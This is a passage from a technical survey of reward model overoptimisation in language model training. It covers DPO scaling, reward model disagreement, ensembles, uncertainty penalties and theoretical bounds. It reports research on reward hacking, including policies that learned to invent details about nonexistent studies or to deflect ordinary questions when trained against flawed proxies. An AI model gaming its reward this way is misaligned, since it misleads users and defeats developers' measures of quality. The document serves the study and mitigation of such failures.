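where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to response y and π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability. The policy therefore doubles as an implicit reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They used three sizes of model and seven values of β, which controls how far the policy moves, and had GPT-4 compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, though IPO was the least affected. Policies with a loose constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost at once.

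Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact formula.

A small example shows how the fall can happen without a separate reward model. Suppose there are three possible responses, which the starting policy produces equally often. The data contains two comparisons between the first and second responses, and each response won once. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for these two responses, and it is lowest when they are equally likely. A policy that produces each of them half the time minimises the loss, but so does one that produces each of them 1% of the time and the third response, which nobody judged, 98% of the time. In a toy problem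 with longer sequences, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

Fitting a reward model leaves the third response's score just as undetermined, but a developer can inspect the scores or penalise doubtful ones before they affect the model's behaviour. DPO skips this stage, so the ambiguity affects behaviour directly.

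### Scoring one model's choices with another

A gold model can show that a peak in the proxy score is false, but not whether a developer could have noticed this using the original judgements alone. If other reward models fitted to the same data give the chosen response a much lower score, the data never supported the peak.

For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source.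 The first two used human comparisons, and the third used labels for whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on the assistant task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The researchers used each model to pick the best of n responses, then scored that response with the other models. To give the models' scores a common level, they added a small term to the loss that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The table shows the results for Reddit summaries with the largest models.

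| n | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining | How often two models with different pretraining chose the same winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 26% |

At n = 64, the reward model used to select the response scored it 2.21 above its average for a single random response. Models with different pretraining gave a gain of 1.68, or 76% as much. Models with the same pretraining gave 89% as much, so varying only the fine-tuning seed understates the disagreement. Models with the same pretraining probably make similar mistakes because they start from the same learned features. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained with different seeds probably had this weakness too.

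Larger models did not close the gap. The confirmed share at n = 64 was 80% for the smallest models, 74% for the middle size and 76% for the largest.

Two models with different pretraining chose different best-of-16 winners between 55% and 61% of the time, across both human-preference tasks and all three sizes. Random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the models still had a lot in common. Some of the disagreement may also be harmless, since several of the 16 responses may be about equally good. The cross-scores are a better measure of the harm, and they show that most of the gain also appeared in the other models' scores.

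For the largest models, the confirmed share of the gain was 76% at n = 2, 16 and 64. The shrinkage formula predicts a constant share when errors are independent and equally large for all responses. Up to 64 samples, then, these reward models showed ordinary selection of noise, with no sign that rare, badly overrated responses dominated the selection.

During reinforcement learning for Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues took five responses to each prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, most of all under a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. Part of the fall could be because a policy that has settled on one style may write five similar responses, which are hard to rank. But quality also fell in some runs. The next table shows results for the assistant task, with policies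 trained against single reward models and judged by a larger T5 model fitted to the same human data.

| KL penalty | Reward model with 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.51 | 2.32 |
| 0.01 | not reported | not reported | 2.25 |

As the penalty weakens and the policy moves further, each column either rises and then falls or falls from the start. With larger reward models, the decline begins after more optimisation. This matches Gao and colleagues' finding, though the labels here come from people rather than a gold model. The figures may be too favourable, because the judge was trained on the same data as the reward models. Scoring with a separate language model that had not seen that data showed more cases of decline.

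Eisenstein and colleagues went on to combine the models' scores, which helped but did not remove failures that all the models shared.

### Why held-out accuracy misses the disagreement

Two reward models that are each right on 70% of pairs may be right on different pairs. They agree on every pair if they make exactly the same errors, but on only 40% if their errors never coincide, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how often they agree.

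Accuracy also gives every pair equal weight, even though an optimiser selects for the highest-scoring responses. In the earlier example, 1% of responses were odd and had large scoring errors. Only about 2% of random pairs include an odd response, so a reward model that misranked all of them would lose at most two points of accuracy. Yet at n = 1,000, an odd response was selected more than half the time.

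Gao and colleagues suggested that two reward models with equal loss on held-out data would withstand optimisation equally well, and found some weak evidence for this. The cross-scoring results do not contradict it, because optimising against either model can lose the same amount of quality on average even when the two overrate quite different responses. A developer needs to know where the models differ to tell which high scores to distrust.

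A judge's overall correlation with reference scores can overstate how well it picks the best response. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Across all responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have given. This method picked the best of the four responses 32% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

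Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to good answers from every model and others to poor ones, and GPT-5 could partly tell which were which. Such differences accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Combining these figures, within-prompt agreement contributed

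0.27 × √(0.19 × 0.26) ≈ 0.06

of the overall 0.47. If every GPT-5 score were replaced by its average for the prompt, the overall correlation would rise slightly, to about 0.48, although the scores could no longer distinguish between any two responses to the same prompt.

Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave equal scores to 67% of pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. That test included some easy pairs, and the benefit was less consistent when choosing among four responses instead of two.

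Landesberg studied a general language model used as a judge, with no training against its scores. A reward model fitted to comparisons avoids part of the problem, because its scores rarely tie and its accuracy already measures how well it ranks responses to the same prompt. A milder version remains because prompts where one response is obviously better raise the accuracy of every reward model, while best-of-n often involves choosing among close candidates.

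### Accuracy and results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often test reward models by optimising against them and examining the results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually contain responses from other models, whereas reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the current policy's responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares benchmark accuracy with the results of training. In one group of eight strong reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score, 55.5, produced the best policy. But the policies in that group all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, so their order may be due to chance.

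*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for image captions. Retraining a reward model on verified outputs of the policy made it better at picking captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

The conflict is clearest in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which trained language models to judge pairs of stories, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out stories at every size. But when the judges were used to train story-writing policies, the gold judge rated the policies trained with immediate judges higher in seven of eight matched comparisons.

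With judges of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. The policy trained by the immediate judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the worse result. A smaller check with another judge was inconclusive.

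Reward models trained on the same comparisons still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) fitted ten scoring layers on top of one shared language model. Their scores for the same response varied. The gaps between their scores for two responses also varied, so constant offsets between the scoring layers cannot explain all the disagreement. Disagreement between published reward models is harder to interpret. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that one such model agreed with a second on the best response twice as often as with a third, but these models were trained on different datasets and may reflect different preferences.

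Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, combined the two experimental designs. Two gold models together defined true quality, and the proxies came from two language model families, Qwen and Llama. The Qwen proxy learned faster, so the researchers trained it on 3,000 comparisons and the Llama proxy on 20,000 from the same pool, which brought both to 79.8% held-out accuracy. They then trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each proxy.

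By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off and barely fell, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. In a run with a much weaker penalty, the decline was larger but still small. In a separate best-of-64 test, the unmatched share fell from 42% for proxies fitted to 5,000 comparisons to 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

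Policies trained against the two proxies developed opposite habits. The researchers asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about the nonexistent things 97% to 100% of the time and left 10% of the ordinary questions unanswered. Those trained against the Llama proxy invented details 17% to 30% of the time, but left 67% to 98% of the ordinary questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

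The starting policies already invented details 83% to 95% of the time, so the Llama proxy changed behaviour more. Wang and colleagues found that the Qwen proxy scored invented details above an honest admission of uncertainty, whereas the Llama proxy did not reward them and came to score deflection higher, and they traced the difference in behaviour to these scores. The different pretraining and unequal amounts of data may both have contributed. A developer comparing the two proxies by held-out accuracy could not have foreseen that they would produce such different policies.

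## Ensembles, posteriors and penalties for uncertainty, from 2023

A developer who has both the Qwen and the Llama proxy can at least distrust a response that only one of them rates highly. From 2023, researchers tested ways of doing this for language models. They first used several complete reward models, and later estimated a score's uncertainty with methods that needed less compute.

### Three rules for combining scores

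Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores that several reward models give the same response:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean and λ sets the price of disagreement.

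Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Individual scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 6, 1, 1, 1, 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.42 |

A developer who had only the first model would choose B by a wide margin. The mean, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, also favours B, because one extreme score outweighs three low ones. The minimum favours A, as does the variance penalty for any λ above 0.08.

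Taking the minimum score across the ensemble gives protection as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. If each of five models independently had an even chance of overrating an odd response, all five would do so only 3% of the time. The size of the ensemble acts as a tuning parameter, although Coste and colleagues count the lack of one as an advantage of the minimum. When scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of a hundred is 2.5 below, mirroring Smith and Winkler's figures for the highest of many estimates. Using the minimum therefore counteracts the overestimation that comes from choosing the response with the highest score.

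The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same ranking.

### Why the scores need a common level

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain the constant offset that each model can add to all its scores for a prompt. Suppose the first model scores every response 10 points lower, so that it gives A −8 and B −4. Its predicted preferences don't change, but its score is now always the minimum, so the minimum ranks B higher, the response this model overrates. The variance penalty now also ranks B higher, at −2.2 against −8.0 for A, because the offset swamps the disagreement about quality. The mean still ranks the two responses as before, since the offset lowers both means by 2.

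The small term that Eisenstein and colleagues added to the loss removes most of these offsets. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and warns that practitioners often overlook it, which can make the models appear to disagree far more than they do. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that subtracting each model's overall average still leaves offsets that are specific to a prompt. In best-of-n, a developer could instead subtract each model's average score over the n candidates for that prompt.

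### Tests with a gold judge

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. Their gold judge was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, fitted to human preferences, and their policy had 1.4 billion parameters. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the gold judge's labels to imitate disagreement between raters. Each ensemble had five reward models, which had 44 million parameters each in the main tests. The five models had the same pretraining and training data, and differed only in the order of the data and the starting values of the last layer.

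Flipped labels are aleatoric noise, but they also leave more epistemic uncertainty. A label that is wrong a quarter of the time carries at most 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reliable one, so the same number of comparisons provides much less information about the true reward.

For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. With the noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean still led to overoptimisation, while using the minimum or the variance penalty showed none.

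Percentages of a reward model's score are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale's zero is. The researchers also counted how often the ensemble's final response had a higher gold score than a single reward model's. For best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter models and noisy labels, this happened 57.8% of the time with the mean, 58.3% with the minimum and 58.2% with the variance penalty. The rules differed more in reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps. These are the PPO win rates against single models for the smallest and largest reward models, again with noisy labels.

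| Rule | Best-of-n, 7 million parameters | Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | PPO, 7 million | PPO, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7% | 72.3% | 50.8% | 56.2% |
| Variance penalty | 61.3% | 73.8% | 59.0% | 63.1% |

With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also reduced performance considerably. The ensemble therefore let the policy move much further before its quality suffered.

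The variance between the models suggests why. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on the mean reward, but only by about 20% when training included a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses on which the models disagreed. The smaller increase under the penalty doesn't prove that the responses were good, because the penalty also optimises the policy for agreement between the models, even when they agree on a mistake.

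Held-out loss did not identify which models were vulnerable to overoptimisation. In one set of five, the model with the highest loss did not suffer from it, while some with lower losses did. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth model helped little. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to expect diminishing returns. It proves that if the reward models are unbiased, a policy trained on the average of k of them approaches the best possible result at a rate of 1/√k. Going from one model to four halves 1/√k, and halving it again takes sixteen models. If the models share a bias, the policy converges to the policy that the biased reward favours.

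### Tests with human comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models fitted to human judgements into ensembles of five. In one kind of ensemble, the members had different pretraining; in the other, they shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. The next table shows how often the best of 64 Reddit summaries beat a summary from the starting policy, according to the larger T5 judge. The reward models each had 3 billion parameters, and the win rate with a single one was 85.3%.

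| Rule | Different pretraining | Different fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% |

When scores were combined by taking the mean, ensembles with varied pretraining gained 4.7 points over a single model, and those with varied fine-tuning gained 2.0. This fits the earlier cross-scoring results, in which models with the same pretraining agreed too often with one another's choices. How the scores were combined mattered less than which models were in the ensemble, and none of the cautious rules beat the mean. But with reward models of 220 million parameters and varied pretraining, two cautious rules did slightly better than the mean. The mean reached 72.1%, the minimum 72.7% and the standard-deviation penalty 73.1%.

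The separate language model, which had not seen the human data, also rated ensembles above single reward models. For summaries, it rated ensembles with varied pretraining clearly higher, but for the assistant task its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n.

In reinforcement learning, ensembles delayed the decline. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score of a policy trained on a single model from 1.03 to −0.35. For a policy trained on the mean of five differently pretrained models, the score fell from 1.75 to 1.22. Subtracting the standard deviation from that mean made the fall larger, from 1.70 to 0.64. With the largest reward models, weakening the penalty from 0.025 to 0.01 lowered the single-model policy's score from 2.32 to 2.25 but raised the ensemble policy's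 score from 2.55 to 2.65.

The two studies therefore reach different conclusions about whether averaging is enough, possibly because their conditions differed. Coste and colleagues used smaller models, mislabelled a quarter of the data and searched through up to 12,500 responses, while Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64. A longer search is more likely to find a response that one model scores so highly that that score dominates the mean. The audit in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, with five judges and 32 candidates, likewise found no rule that clearly chose better responses than the mean. Explicit caution seems to help mainly when labels are noisy, models are small or the search is long.

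### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one expression. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity r with a distribution p, which could be the spread of an ensemble's scores. They then imagine an adversary who may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost proportional to how far Q is from p. The cautious score is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

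min over Q of [average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)] = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each possible reward by e^(−r/β) and rescales, which moves weight to the low scores. Applied to the five models' scores, the formula gives these results.

| β | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 1.05 |

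When β is very large, the penalty for changing p keeps it fixed, and the formula returns the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the formula returns the minimum. The preferred response switches from B to A when β falls below about 5.4.

If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly

μ − σ²/(2β),

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The λ of 0.5 in the first table thus corresponds to β = 1. But the exact formula gives B a score of 1.44 at β = 1, whereas the variance penalty gives 0.42, which is lower than any of the five models' scores. B's large variance comes from one very high score, and the variance penalty treats an unexpectedly high score as being as bad as an unexpectedly low one.

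Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance version for small ensembles. When β is small, one very low score can dominate the exact formula, and a handful of models is too few to estimate much about the shape of p beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate, with five models, has a typical error of about 71% of the true value.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β to the weight of the KL penalty in training, which would leave no λ to tune, though they note that the two play different roles and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this default. Their KL weight of 0.01 would make λ 50, a hundred times the value that worked best for them in best-of-n, and B would lose 188 points. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so the default remains untested.

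Their second derivation leads to the opposite attitude. It treats e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averages that probability over p. The resulting score is

β log E[exp(r/β)],

which is never below the mean and rises with uncertainty. At β = 1, B scores 4.4. One model would multiply B's probability by e⁶, or about 400, and the other four by between 3 and 12, so the average multiplier is 85. A's is 7.4. If the starting policy produced both equally often, the optimised policy would produce B about 11 times as often as A.

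Bayesian reasoning does not generally require a bonus for uncertainty, although Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian branch. The bonus comes from averaging e^(r/β) instead of r. If a developer wants to maximise average quality minus the KL penalty, the objective is linear in r, so averaging it over p leaves only the mean of r, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.

### When caution beats the posterior mean

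If the posterior is correct, optimising its mean gives the highest average quality, and a penalty for uncertainty can only lower that average. The argument for a penalty depends on the posterior being wrong or the developer wanting something other than a high average.

An ensemble's mean is usually not a posterior mean. Its members fit the comparisons without using prior knowledge of how good responses tend to be, so surprising scores are not shrunk towards a prior mean. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the variance between the models is a fair estimate of the squared error in their mean. The shrinkage formula then gives B a score of 2.3 × 4/(4 + 3.76), or 1.2, and leaves A at 2.0. Even a risk-neutral developer who knew this prior would choose A.

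A variance penalty can partly stand in for the missing prior. For a score μ with a small error variance σ² and a prior variance s² around zero, shrinkage gives approximately

μ − (μ/s²) · σ².

This is a variance penalty with λ = μ/s². The approximation breaks down when the error variance is as large as B's. For below-average responses, shrinkage would raise the score while a penalty would lower it, but an optimiser selects high-scoring responses, and for those both corrections lower the score.

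Caution also helps when the developer knows whether a reward model's scores tend to be too high or too low. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that judge unfinished solutions by estimating the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. Developers often make the training labels by having a strong language model complete each unfinished solution many times, then use the reward model to guide a weaker one. If the strong model would succeed from some step 80% of the time and the weaker one 50%, a reward model that has learned its labels perfectly will still overestimate the weaker model's chance of success by 30 percentage points.

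Qiao and colleagues' method gives more weight to the ensemble members that a separate network predicts will be reliable on the given problem. It then multiplies each weight by e^(−r/β), as Hahami and colleagues' adversary does, and takes the weighted average. Qiao and colleagues report more accurate estimates and better selection of solutions on tests that combine images and text. But a weighted average cannot fall below the lowest member's score, so if every member has learned the strong model's 80%, no reweighting will bring the estimate down to 50%.

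Another reason for caution is to limit the worst case, though whether it does so depends on how the worst case is measured. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) shows that choosing the option with the highest lower bound is close to the best possible worst-case rule if losses count for less on problems where the best option's value is hard to predict. Without that weighting, as *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) summarises the result, this pessimistic rule is only one of many that are equally good in the worst case. The weighting is better suited to a developer who wants to do reliably at least as well as familiar good responses than to one who hopes to discover unusual and much better ones.

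*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) describes drawing models at random from the posterior during training, with no explicit penalty, so that the policy cannot keep exploiting one model's errors. Where data is plentiful, the sampled models make similar predictions and the policy improves steadily. For reward models, though, many small updates with randomly drawn scores should roughly add up to training on the posterior mean. Sampling would then protect against the errors of a single model, but not against a posterior that is too optimistic.

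### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Instead of training several complete reward models, developers can keep a single large model frozen and train several small adapters, sets of extra parameters that modify its layers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes these adapters compact. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, object that adapters save memory but not much time, because every adapter must still score each response during policy training. The adapters also share their pretraining and differ only in fine-tuning, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the weaker source of variety.

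Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty from the last layer of one reward model. With e for the features of a response, their measure is

b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where M adds up e eᵀ over the responses in the training data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b sets the width of the interval. This closely resembles the standard deviation that the Laplace approximation gives for a linear last layer. A developer can compute M⁻¹ once, after which each new response adds very little work. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, so for real models it offers motivation more than a guarantee.

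The Laplace matrix H counts only the differences between the two responses in a comparison, while M counts the features of each response separately. This could matter if, for example, both responses in every comparison cite the same number of sources. M would then contain a lot of data about citations, even though the comparisons give no evidence of whether raters like them.

The larger change in Zhang and colleagues' method, called AdvPO, is to apply caution to the whole policy instead of to each response. AdvPO looks for the single plausible set of last-layer weights under which the policy does worst compared with some reference responses, such as good answers written by people. Let g be the policy's average features minus the average features of the reference responses. For a linear last layer, the penalty is then

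b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g).

The earlier reward model with two features and precisions of 100 and 2 shows the difference. Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often, with features (1, 10) and (1, −10), and rewards are measured from zero. The reward for each response has a standard deviation of 7.1, so a penalty per response would be severe. The average features are (1, 0), and the reward for that average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, because any error in the second weight overrates one response and underrates the other by the same amount. If the policy instead moved all its responses in the same poorly measured direction, for example by making every answer longer, the errors would not cancel and the penalty would remain large.

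Zhang and colleagues proved that AdvPO is less conservative than a penalty on each response. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) shows that a pessimistic learner can lose at most the amount by which it underestimates the best policy's value. Being less conservative therefore reduces the maximum loss, as long as the estimate is still a valid lower bound. The reference responses also fix the origin from which features are measured. Under a simple lower bound, the choice of origin could reverse the ranking. On dialogue and summarisation data, Zhang and colleagues report less overoptimisation and better policies than with standard PPO.

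### Quantiles and calibrated intervals

Pan and colleagues train a reward model to output several quantiles of the reward, such as the values that the reward falls below 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. The loss penalises underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 90% quantile, an estimate that is 1 too low adds 0.9 to the loss and one that is 1 too high adds 0.1, so the best estimate has only a tenth of the rewards above it. The median is the score, and the gaps between quantiles give an interval around it.

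A held-out set then determines how wide the intervals must be. For each held-out example, the method joins neighbouring gaps between quantiles, starting with the narrowest block, and counts how many gaps it needs to cover the known reward. With 1,000 held-out examples and a target of 90%, it uses the 901st smallest count for all new responses. If a new response and the held-out examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the interval contains the true reward at least 90% of the time.

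The method, called UARM, treats a wide interval as a sign of noise and gives that response less weight in the GRPO update. An answer like the padded one in Pan and colleagues' example would therefore count for less. On three preference datasets, the researchers report better calibration and less exploitation of the reward model than with standard GRPO.

The guarantee is weakest where an optimiser does the most damage. Responses from a policy trained to score highly are not exchangeable with a held-out set collected beforehand. Even without that shift, 90% coverage is an average over responses, so the intervals could always miss for an unusual 1% and still meet the target by covering 91% of the rest. Pan and colleagues also prove coverage for each individual response, but only as the amount of data grows without limit and the quantile estimates become exact.

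Unlike an ensemble, quantiles measure mainly aleatoric uncertainty, which is how much rewards vary among similar responses in the training data. For a response unlike any in the data, the network has to extrapolate the quantiles as well as the score, and it can output a narrow interval in the wrong place. The quantile loss also needs numerical ratings, so it does not apply directly to comparisons.

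### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A developer can also penalise responses for being unusual, without estimating how uncertain the score is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a smaller network on ordinary responses to predict the features from an inner layer of a reward model. The prediction error is small for responses like those in training and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones. Yu and colleagues subtract this error from the reward, reversing a reinforcement learning technique that adds it to encourage exploration. Training the smaller network requires prompts and sampled responses but no human labels.

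The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to generate up to 512 answers per question, and the small network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard varied reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best sample size and at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best / 512 |
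|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Novelty penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

The combination did best on the familiar problems, where it removed most of the decline. On the other two sets it recovered only part of the loss. Choosing the most typical answer worked better there, because the reward model's score was so unreliable that including it reduced accuracy. These tasks have definite right answers, and typical answers may be correct more often than unusual ones. On open-ended prompts, a preference for typical answers could exclude the most original good responses.

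GSM8K accuracy at 512 samples was 81.0% when the small network predicted the reward model's own features, but at most 74.9% when it predicted the outputs of a random network, as in the original exploration technique. The reward model's learned features are more likely to reflect the kinds of unfamiliarity that affect its score.

The method measures distance from the starting policy's typical responses, not from the comparisons that trained the reward model. Like the KL penalty, it is therefore weak against responses that the policy often produces but no rater has judged. But it can distinguish between two equally improbable responses if one has ordinary features and the other has strange ones, which the KL penalty cannot do.

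### Comparing the estimators directly

Most of these studies tested one estimator with their own models and data. *RewardUQ* compares four under the same conditions: several small networks on top of one frozen language model, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, a Bayesian linear last layer, and Monte Carlo dropout, which scores each response several times with different features randomly switched off. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, though the LoRA ensemble and dropout needed too much compute to test above 4 billion. The training comparisons came from three preference datasets, and the models were tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark.

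A prediction counts as confident if the intervals around the two scores do not overlap. An estimator gains points for confident predictions that are right and loses points for confident ones that are wrong. By this measure, no estimator was best in every setting. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell below the small networks when the training data came from UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. To save computing, this version of the Bayesian layer gave every comparison the same weight. The full formula would give a comparison with even predicted odds about 25 times the weight of one with a 99% predicted outcome, so the results may understate what the method can do.

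The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of estimator. The Bayesian layer and the small networks cannot change the features they depend on, and they did much better when the starting model was already trained to predict preferences. When it was a general language model, as in most earlier work, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also adjust the features. Gains shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

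*RewardUQ* leaves out best-of-n and policy training, to assess the quality of the estimates separately from the details of optimisation. Its ranking therefore doesn't settle which estimator a developer should use against overoptimisation. An estimator can do well on a fixed benchmark by assigning high uncertainty to close comparisons, and still assign low uncertainty to the strange responses an optimiser would find.

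## What can be proved about optimising a learned reward, from 2023

Experiments show how particular reward models fail. From 2023, researchers also used the theory of offline reinforcement learning to prove results that cover every reward model meeting certain conditions. Some proofs show that maximising the best-fitting reward can fail however much data there is, while a cautious method succeeds with the same data.

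### An accurate fit with a bad maximum

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights of limited size. They then bound the error of the maximum-likelihood weights. Take the error in the predicted score gap for each comparison in the data, and compute the root mean square. With d features and n comparisons, this is at most a constant times

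√((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Quadrupling the data roughly halves the bound. In this sense the fitted reward converges to the true one.

A policy that maximises the fitted reward can do badly. The paper's counterexample has four responses and, in its simplest form, two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. Suppose raters compare A with B 10,000 times and B with C once, and the rater in that single comparison picks B.

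| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

B is worse than C, but a rater will pick B 27% of the time. When that happens, the fit exaggerates the single result, as it did for the option that raters compared only once in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, and the first weight rises to the size limit, at about 1.4. The fitted reward then ranks A first, so the policy earns −0.9 when it could have earned 0.1. More comparisons of A with B would not help, because both have the first feature. The fit is still accurate on average. The gap between B and C is wrong by 2.4, but only one of the 10,001 comparisons is between them, so the root mean square error is about 0.02. Zhu and colleagues proved that in this kind of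 problem the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

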